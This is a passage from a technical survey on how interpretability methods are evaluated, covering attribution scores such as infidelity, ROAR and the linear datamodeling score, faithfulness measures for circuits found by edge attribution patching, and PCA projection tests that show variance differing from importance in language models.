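When n is the total number of features, this property is called completeness. Real methods rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Ancona and colleagues draw random sets of n features and report the correlation between the equation's two sides. In the four-region example with n = 1, the correlation is 1 for the correct values and 0.91 when A's value is doubled.

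Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. If I is the list of changes to the input, and Ii is the change to feature i, then

infidelity = average over I of (sum of Ii·ai − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The first part is the change that the explanation predicts, and the second is the change that occurs. Lower infidelity is better. If we code a region as 1 when present and 0 when removed, the correct values in the example have an infidelity of 0. If A's value is doubled, the prediction is wrong by 0.4 when A is removed, so removing each region once gives an infidelity of 0.4²/4 = 0.04. For inputs on other scales, each aᵢ must be a value per unit of change, so evaluators must first convert the output of methods such as integrated gradients.

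The evaluator has to choose which changes to average over, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this choice determines which explanation gets the best infidelity score. The best explanation is the gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley values for removing groups of features with a particular mix of sizes. If the only change replaces the whole input with a single baseline, every complete method has an infidelity of zero. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the changes. For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel contain most of the same information.

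Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply the same idea to language models. Each source, such as a sentence in a document, gets an attribution value for its influence on a statement the model generated. They repeatedly remove sources at random, each with probability one half, and each time record the probability that the model would still generate the statement. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the summed values of the remaining sources.

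The score uses only the order of the sums, but that order depends on the sizes of the values. In the four-region example, A alone gives an output of 0.4, and B and C together give 0.5. If A's value is 0.8, the sums put these two cases in the wrong order. The table shows which alterations can change each score.

| Score | Double the top value | Add a constant to every value | Multiply every value by ten |
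|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | no | no | no |
| MAS | yes | yes | no |
| Sensitivity-n, as a correlation | yes | no | no |
| Linear datamodeling score | yes | yes | no |
| Infidelity | yes | yes | yes |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the score to test their method, AT2, which uses the model's attention to predict the effect of removals. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head from 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each. They tested it on three language models, with 400 examples from each dataset. They also measured the drop in log-probability after removing the top five sources. On both measures, AT2 beat gradients and a plain average of the attention heads. The plain average did especially badly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which requires running the language model at least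 32 more times per example.

AT2 and the separate linear models both learn from random removals, so they train on the quantity that the linear datamodeling score measures. Their high scores show that a sum of attribution values can predict the effects of these removals well, but are weaker evidence about other changes, such as rewriting a sentence.

### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to all these tests is that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the missing pixels were important or because the image is unusual. This may be why pituitary tumours had the best deletion score but the worst insertion score in the brain-tumour experiment.

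In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it. A large drop in accuracy in a deletion test is therefore weak evidence that the removed pixels were important, unless it is much larger than the drop for random pixels.

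**Retraining.** In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. MAS, however, consistently ranked guided backpropagation above the two other methods it was compared with. Two methods that take the mean square or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better than random.

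ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. *GANMEX* also points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its results reflect the key features of the dataset more than the original model. If a classifier relies on a laterality marker, a new network trained without markers may learn to use the lungs instead and be almost as accurate. ROAR would then give a low score to a heatmap that correctly showed the original classifier's reliance on the marker.

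Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an experiment that shows how testing with retraining differs from testing without it. They generated data with 16 features that shared a common source of noise, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was wrong. But the best linear model for these data uses the 12 features as suppressors, to cancel the shared noise. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on them, while ROAR correctly showed which features carry information about the label.

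Redundant features can also make ROAR uninformative. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) explained a network that predicts house prices in Bangalore. They scored insertion by the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. Kernel SHAP scored 0.63, integrated gradients 0.57 and a random order −0.02. But in the ROAR test, the error rose at about the same rate throughout, as if the features ranked first mattered no more than the rest. Hama and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may have made up for the missing ones, or that neither method finds the features that matter for accuracy. They add that ROAR concerns a model's accuracy, not any specific prediction.

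A ROAR score can improve even when the explanation contains no new information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed heatmaps in ways that used neither the model nor the data, and often obtained better scores. They attribute this to blurry heatmaps scoring better, which also happened in ROAD, a variant of the test. This fits an earlier result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's heatmaps alone removed the difference.

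**Better filling.** Researchers can keep the original model and fill the gaps with something closer to its training data than grey. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, replaced one laterality marker with another. For tabular data, Hama and colleagues took the replacement values from another real house. They considered only houses that differed from the first in at least 12 features, took the 20 most similar, and chose the one whose predicted price differed most. The test then measures which features account for the difference in predicted price between these two houses, which is narrower than measuring which features matter to the prediction in general.

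For images, realistic filling usually requires a generative model, which takes effort to build and can introduce errors. The model may also restore the evidence that was removed. If it fills a missing patch of diseased lung by extending the disease around it, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the patch looks unimportant. A test with realistic filling therefore measures how much information the patch adds to what is already in its surroundings.

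**Several baselines.** Repeating the test with different baselines (the values that replace removed inputs) shows whether a result depends on one of them. Each baseline needs another set of model runs, and the results may conflict. Hama and colleagues tried this on data from electron collisions at CERN, using a network that predicts the mass of a pair of particles from 16 features. LIME had a higher insertion score than gradient times input when the baseline was a similar real collision (17.3 against 7.6), but a lower one when it was the average of all collisions (11.9 against 21.6). The average collision is physically impossible, because its particles have almost no charge. Kernel SHAP scored highest with both baselines, which is better evidence in its favour than either result alone.

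Two tests can give conflicting results and both be correct. Hama and colleagues describe an image with a few pixels altered to make the classifier choose another class. A deletion test that replaces pixels with those from the altered image shows that a few pixels decide the class. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that many do. A few changes are enough to mislead the classifier, but it needs many pixels to recognise the object from a blur.

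### Features that work together

In the four-region example, each region had the same effect whatever else was missing. Real features often interact, so removing them one at a time can give a different result from removing them in groups. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features. Added alone, the first raises the output from 0 to 3, the second to 2 and the third to 1. The effects of the first two overlap, so together they add less than 5. If the overlap is 1.5, they add 3.5, and all three add 4.5.

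| Feature | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Feature 2 ranks above feature 3 when we add each one alone, but below it when we remove each one alone. Both rankings are correct, because feature 2 has more to contribute than feature 3, but feature 1 already supplies most of what feature 2 would add.

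Shapley values rank feature 2 second, but the best order for the insertion test puts it last. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, while the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, and so a larger area under the curve. An interaction affects the curve only once all its features have been added, so adding feature 2 last delays its overlap with feature 1. Shapley values instead split that overlap equally between the two features. Hama and colleagues stress that this difference is not an error in either measure. They also prove that the Shapley order is always best for models such as logistic regression, which apply an increasing function to a sum of separate feature terms.

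No list of three values can predict every removal here. The losses from removing one feature at a time are correct by definition for single features, but they predict a loss of 2 for features 1 and 2 together, when the true loss is 3.5. The Shapley values are correct for this pair, but they predict a loss of 2.25 for feature 1 alone, when the true loss is 1.5. Some infidelity is therefore unavoidable for a model with interactions. Ancona and colleagues similarly concluded that occlusion suits the effects of single features, that integrated gradients suits joint effects, and that the methods they tested can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Occlusion heatmaps can also change with patch size. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, only large patches made the main subject stand out.

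Interactions also complicate the search for a small set of important regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues note in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) that the best set of k regions may not be the first k in a ranking built one region at a time, because some evidence is useful only in combination. Their method, TRACE, searches for whole sets by trying many masks of k regions, keeping those with the highest model output, and drawing new masks that resemble them. In one example, starting a ranking from such a set raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

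A single mask also corrected false answers, such as "yes" to a question about an object that was not in the image, in 94.4% of cases for one model and 96.0% for another. This is strong evidence that the masks are useful for correcting answers, but weaker evidence about how the models reached their original answers, because the search tries many altered images and selects masks by the model's output on them.

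### When the order is enough

Finding the most important evidence requires only the order of the values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used questions whose answers depend on two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, the answers improved, and it made no difference whether the top passage had a value of 0.4 or 0.8. Deletion, insertion or the drop after removing the top k sources can test such a ranking. If some of the evidence may be redundant, like two markers on the same X-ray, researchers should remove the top k sources together.

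To predict the effect of removing inputs, attribution values must have the right sizes as well as the right order. If a hospital wants to know how far a risk score would fall without two particular test results, values of 3 and 2 are useful only if removing both lowers the score by about 5. An evaluator can check this with infidelity by removing the kinds of groups the hospital cares about and filling in the missing values as the hospital would. The linear datamodeling score is enough for choosing which of two removals would have the larger effect, but not for predicting the size of that effect.

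Dividing a score among inputs also requires the size of each contribution, but a removal test can't fully determine how to divide it. A patient with a risk score of 4.5 might want to know how much of it comes from each of three results. If the results interact like the three features in the table, the losses from removing each one separately add up to only 3, and the gains from restoring each one separately add up to 6. The Shapley values add up to 4.5 because they split the overlap equally, which is a fairness rule that no measurement of the model can confirm.

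## Removing parts inside the model

Removing pixels or words shows which inputs an output depends on. Researchers can run the same kind of test inside the network by changing activations while it computes and recording the effect on the output. They test a circuit by disabling everything outside it, and a set of components by keeping only the part of the activations that lies along those components.

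### Attribution values for connections

Circuit researchers treat a transformer language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks (also called MLPs), and each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. An edge is one term in that sum, the output of one earlier node. GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers have studied most, has 32,491 edges.

Activation patching measures what one edge contributes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use pairs of sentences that call for different answers:

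1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are".
2. Run it on a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", where the next word should be "is", and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but replace one edge's activation with the stored one.
4. Record the change in a metric, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

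The corrupted sentence is the baseline. Because the model really produces its activations, this baseline avoids some of the problems with grey patches on images. But an edge that carries the same information in both runs has an effect of zero, even if the model could not work without it.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) patched in this direction for indirect object identification (IOI), the best-known circuit task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". One attention head had a recovery score of 1.02. If the score is a fraction of the gap between the two runs, as Munigety's description suggests, patching this head alone restored the model's whole preference for the right name. Other heads also had positive scores, and one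 had a strongly negative score, so the effects of single parts are not shares of a fixed total.

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for each input. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score of the edge from u to v = (z′u − zu) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input).

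Here zu is the output of node u in the clean run and z′u is its output in the corrupted run. The formula is gradient times input with a baseline, but it assigns an attribution value to each edge instead of each pixel.

EAP also has the same weakness. If the output has levelled off in the clean run, the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge 0, even when patching it would change the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, and five blends were enough.

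Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution shifts. EAP can't use it because the divergence and its gradient are both zero on the clean input.

### The right parts, but no effect

Researchers often judged such methods by overlap, comparing the circuit that a method found with one that people had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead. They ran GPT-2 small on clean inputs while every edge outside the circuit carried its corrupted activation, and rescaled the resulting metric m:

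faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the whole model's score on clean inputs and b′ its score on corrupted ones. On IOI, the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", with b = 3.80 and b′ = 0.03. A circuit with a difference of 3.24 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least that level with 1% to 2% of the edges.

They used six tasks: IOI, verb agreement, naming the country a given capital belongs to, giving the category of an object, continuing a range of years with a later year ("Greater-Than"), and choosing a pronoun after a stereotyped profession. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The gap was about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits, at least 0.2 on capitals, and larger on verbs and categories. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching effects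 quickly passed 0.8.

A circuit could overlap heavily with a hand-made one and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. This means it preferred "Mary" over "John" no more strongly than the whole model does on corrupted sentences, where the model has almost no preference. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

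For example, suppose the true circuit is a chain of ten edges from the input to the output, and a method finds the last nine but replaces the first with an irrelevant edge. The Dice score for the edges is 0.9, and every node may be present. But the first node now receives the corrupted input, and the nine correct edges carry the wrong information to the output, so faithfulness is 0. The missing edge lowers the Dice score by only 0.1, although the behaviour depends on it completely.

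Hanna and colleagues found what is probably a real case in verb agreement. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but was much less faithful. They think the likely reason is one missing edge, from the input to the first feedforward block. Without it, that block computes on "key" instead of "keys" and passes the wrong grammatical number to every later node that uses its output.

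A clean-up step adds to the damage by deleting any node that has no incoming edge in the circuit, then any node that this leaves without one. It removed EAP's circuits entirely at 100 and 200 edges. Hanna and colleagues do not trace the 0% result on IOI to a particular edge, so that result may have another cause.

The accuracy of the individual scores was also a poor guide. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the exact patching effects with less error than EAP, and its overall ranking of the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's, though it did better on the top 50 or so edges. Most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter for any given task, so an agreement score that counts them all is weak evidence about the circuit.

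Overlap is still informative at the extremes. Hanna and colleagues also added three tasks to the original six and ran circuits on each other's tasks. The correlation between node IoU and faithfulness was 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits, which succeed.

In between, overlap was unreliable. The circuits for categories and for capitals had a node IoU of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. Recall depends on the direction, but when Hanna and colleagues tried it, it overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

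### Scoring circuits of every size

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardised these comparisons, using the same kind of faithfulness ratio on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It points out that some researchers had used this ratio to find the parts that help the model do a task, and others to find every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it.

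They therefore defined two scores. Let f be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges. Then

CPR = area under f, and CMD = area between f and 1,

as k goes from 0 to 1. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that they behave like the model. If a circuit leaves out heads that lower the correct answer's logit, f can exceed 1, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

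The table shows results for IOI. For the first column of figures, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit, to measure how well a method's edge scores separate the true edges from the rest. The measure is an AUC, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
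| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but was worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The known circuit belongs to a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a method's overlap score in one model would again have poorly predicted its faithfulness in another.

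CMD gives little weight to small circuits. Mueller and colleagues measured f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joined the points with straight lines. If f is 0 for every circuit up to half the model and 1 for the whole model, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is what random scores get on GPT-2. But if f is 0 up to 1% of the edges and 1 from 2% onwards, CMD is only 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. A method could fail completely at 1% and still beat every method in the GPT-2 column. This matters because small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) supplements CMD and CPR with averages that give small circuits more weight.

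In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on an open competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

A single set of circuits can't produce those two numbers, because CPR can exceed 1 by no more than CMD. The researchers must have selected different edges for each score. This makes sense because choosing the edges with the highest positive scores favours performance, while choosing by absolute size also includes parts that work against the right answer. A circuit that outperforms the model describes the model poorly, though it may be useful to someone who wants to improve the model.

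### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit can't run with missing values, so researchers fill in the edges outside it with activations from another prompt (resampling), average activations, or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this choice affects which circuit looks best.

Researchers took published circuits for four tasks and made many variants of the same size by swapping some parts for others. They scored each variant's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They measured how often the variant reproduced the model's behaviour on another 100 prompts, always using resampling. They counted the pairs in which the more faithful variant reproduced the behaviour less often.

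| Task | Resampling | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When removed parts were replaced with zeros, the worse variant of Greater-Than scored higher on faithfulness in more than half of the pairs. In those pairs, its behaviour score was 25.5 percentage points lower on average than the other variant's. Even with resampling instead of zeros, this reversal occurred in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits from real discovery methods, including EAP and EAP-IG.

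Some reversals are unavoidable. KL divergence compares whole distributions while the second test measures only the answer, and with 100 prompts each, close pairs will sometimes swap by chance. The second test also runs the circuit with parts replaced, so it does not directly measure the intact model. The increase in reversals when parts are replaced with averages or zeros is more informative, because only the replacement changed.

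Geng and colleagues then restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent cases, and the wrong preference reversed in 96 of them. This is strong evidence that replacement values can cause a reversal, but it does not show how often they do, because the researchers had selected both the cases and the signals.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores from −0.85 to 0.42 for EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2, found and tested on different versions of the task. The lowest score came from a circuit for sentences with three people, tested on sentences of the same kind. A negative score means the circuit's output was further from the clean result than the corrupted run's output.

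An average can also hide failures on individual inputs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns. The result also depends on how researchers average. Hanna and colleagues computed one ratio from the totals for a task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies EAP-IG and the 85% threshold to newer models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, computes a ratio for each pair of inputs and then averages the ratios. Suppose the clean and corrupted metrics differ by 4 on one pair and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit recovers 2 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75, while the ratio of the totals is 2.3/4.1 = 0.56. An average of ratios can therefore pass the threshold because of one pair whose clean and corrupted metrics barely differ.

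### Sufficient is not necessary

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, not whether the model depends on it. If a model has two separate pathways and either is enough, each has a faithfulness of 1, but removing only one changes nothing. The same problem arose for pixels with the two markers on an X-ray. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds a score called kill, measured by patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Kill is 1 if this does as much damage as patching everything, and it would be 0 for each of the two pathways.

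In one of Munigety's experiments, fifteen sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small each responded strongly to one particular name. The logit difference averaged 3.73, and removing one feature lowered it by about 0.7, in the direction expected from its name. With all fifteen removed, the model was still correct on 98% of the prompts.

Together, the fifteen features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full autoencoder explained 99.7%. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56, though from few features). A score for how well a label matches a neuron's activity would therefore have been highest for the features with smaller effects.

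*CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits on six measures, including whether a circuit is sufficient in isolation and whether the discovery method finds the same circuit again in a new sample of data. Its stated reason for using several measures is that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods on a single faithfulness score.

### Keeping only the leading components

The equivalent test for PCA components replaces a layer's activations with their projection onto the first few components, then runs the rest of the network. If the output stays the same, the model did not need the discarded directions for those inputs.

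In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models appeared to do this in two steps, with the first layer computing the nesting depth at each position and the second using it to find the open bracket.

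An attention head does the search by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and used a singular value decomposition to find their leading directions. They then ran the model with the keys and queries projected onto those directions.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on structures seen in training. A structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure. On structures absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to fail on new structures.

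A likely reason is that the decomposition ranks directions by how much the sample varies along them. The sample varies little along a direction that matters only for unusual structures, so that direction is among the first removed.

Simplifying can also make a model look better than it is. In a separate test, Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's spread of attention with full attention to the single best match. The simplified model matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. They also found gaps between the simplified and original versions of larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code, especially on other programming languages. The gaps were widest for predictions that follow a strict rule and smaller where many local clues help.

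A low-variance direction can also matter on familiar inputs, as in the earlier experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. An easy feature determined one of the network's two outputs and a hard feature, whether the sum of four bits is odd, determined the other, so the two features were equally important by design. A network that kept only its two leading components would probably get the easy output right and perform at chance on the hard one.

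The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared once they counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant bits, not just to whether their sum was odd. Much of what the network had stored for the hard feature was therefore information about the bits used to compute it, which a search for the feature itself would miss.

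### 95% of the variance, 73 times the perplexity

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran the projection test on GPT-2, keeping only the leading components of the activations passed between layers in blocks 3 to 8. The table shows the effect on perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
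|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Eight components explain enough variance that they would count as an excellent summary, but the model is useless when restricted to them. The projection is applied to several blocks in a row, so errors in one block feed into the next, and applying it to a single layer might do less harm. Even so, losing 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity.

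Salfati explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. But when Salfati added equal amounts of noise along each direction, the output was about equally sensitive to all of them. Importance should then follow variance, and keeping the leading components should have worked. It didn't, so the formula must be incomplete.

Salfati also compared PCA with CCA on the larger model Mistral 7B. The top 128 PCA directions of a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best matched the final layer's activations by CCA. Salfati takes this as evidence that high-variance directions are almost unrelated to those that predict the output.

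The 4% needs a chance level beside it. Salfati does not define overlap, but a common measure is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give its expected value for two random subspaces with p and q dimensions in a space of d:

expected overlap = max(p, q) / d.

Here that is 128/4,096, or about 3.1%. If Salfati used this measure, the PCA and CCA directions overlapped about as much as random ones would. This fits the claim that they are unrelated, but unreliable CCA directions would give the same result.

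The CCA directions may be partly an artefact of the sample. Salfati fitted them on 8,192 tokens, and the two layers have 4,096 neurons each. By the counting rule for CCA, that is just few enough tokens to force one perfect correlation even between tables of pure noise. Salfati added a regularisation term, which limits the problem, and the CCA directions did predict the final layer better than the PCA directions. It is still unclear how much of the 4% reflects the model and how much reflects the sample. The perplexity table is better evidence that variance and importance can differ.

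### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, have enormous activations in a few dimensions. Earlier research linked these massive activations to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

A direction with rare, large values can dominate PCA. If one direction has the value 100 on one token in every hundred and 0 on the rest, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If all the other directions together have a variance of 7, the first component explains 99/106, or 93%, of the total variance. But the large direction has the same value on 99 of every 100 tokens, so it can't help tell those tokens apart.

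Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share in the middle layer of several models.

| Model | Variance along the first component |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |

In Llama, leaving out the first token of each text lowered the share of variance explained from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, it stayed at 99.7% because the large activations also occur at other tokens. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% in an early and a middle layer but 11% in the last. Explained variance can therefore be excellent or poor depending on which layer is chosen or whether the first token is included.

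This may explain part of Salfati's result. Two components accounted for 90% of the variance after block 3, and eight accounted for about 95% in the projection test. If the first two mostly reflect massive activations, the other six captured only about half of the remaining variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because by the same calculation 64 components captured about nine tenths of the remaining variance, and perplexity was still 524.

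The dominant component also inflates scores for sparse autoencoders. If it holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the first component. Measured against the total variance, the error looked about 890 times smaller than it was for the part of the activations that varies with the content.

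The component is necessary for the model to run, though it carries little information about what most of the text says. Delisle and Tan took 141 Qwen features that partly point along it and removed only that part of their contribution. The model's loss rose by 6.1 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 450.

Massive activations can mislead removal tests too. Delisle and Tan ranked autoencoder features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second autoencoder trained with a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

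They attribute this to several features together rebuilding the first component. Each points partly along it and partly sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Suppose two features rebuild a signal of size 1, and each points 80 degrees away from it, on opposite sides. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves 8.3, because the other's sideways part no longer cancels. The test makes each feature look vital, although other pairs of features could rebuild the signal equally well.

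When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without the first component and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Excluding features that point along this component from the ranking worked about as well.

### When components do preserve behaviour

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as their binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. They kept the first few components of the activations, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy, although the number varied by layer.

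The numbers also lay in order along a helix in the first three components. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to them and then altered it. Stretching the helix shifted all the predicted energies by a constant, much as the largest term in the standard physics formula does, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. They needed this evidence because PCA can produce wave-like patterns even when the data contain none.

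This may have worked because the inputs are two whole numbers and the main output changes fairly smoothly with them, so a few directions can hold most of the information the network needs. Next-token prediction requires far more distinctions, many of them rare. Kitouni and colleagues cite a method that uses PCA to shrink language models without much loss of performance, so Salfati's result doesn't hold for all language models either. The outcome depends on how many components the researchers discard, and in which layers.

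Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative to PCA for finding directions in language models, and they reconstruct activations more accurately. With 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained, which was less than 64 principal components left.

That advantage did not hold consistently in a test of what the directions do. In the second part of *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues start with a guess about a concept a model uses, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. They run the model on that sum but replace the features thought to represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the guess is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the output changes, or stays the same, as predicted.

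The table gives averages over layers. For neurons, PCA and autoencoders, a trained mask determined which features to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns directions from examples of the concept.

| Concept and model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question, Gemma-2-2B | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Answer to a question about colour, Gemma-2-2B | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
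| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

Neither PCA nor the autoencoders beat plain neurons in any row. PCA was ahead of the autoencoder on science questions, far behind on colours, and about level on the other two. The mask selected components by their effect on the output, so PCA's losses did not come from choosing the wrong components by variance.

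The poor result on colours probably has a simpler cause, which is too little data. Mueller and colleagues had only about 100 examples for that task, which limits PCA to about 99 directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions.

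## Whether the scores agree with each other and help people

In the circuit benchmark, exact patching was the best method by one score and worse than random by another. Heatmap metrics and similarity measures show similar conflicts. To choose a method, a researcher needs to know whether one of the scores is faulty or they measure different things.

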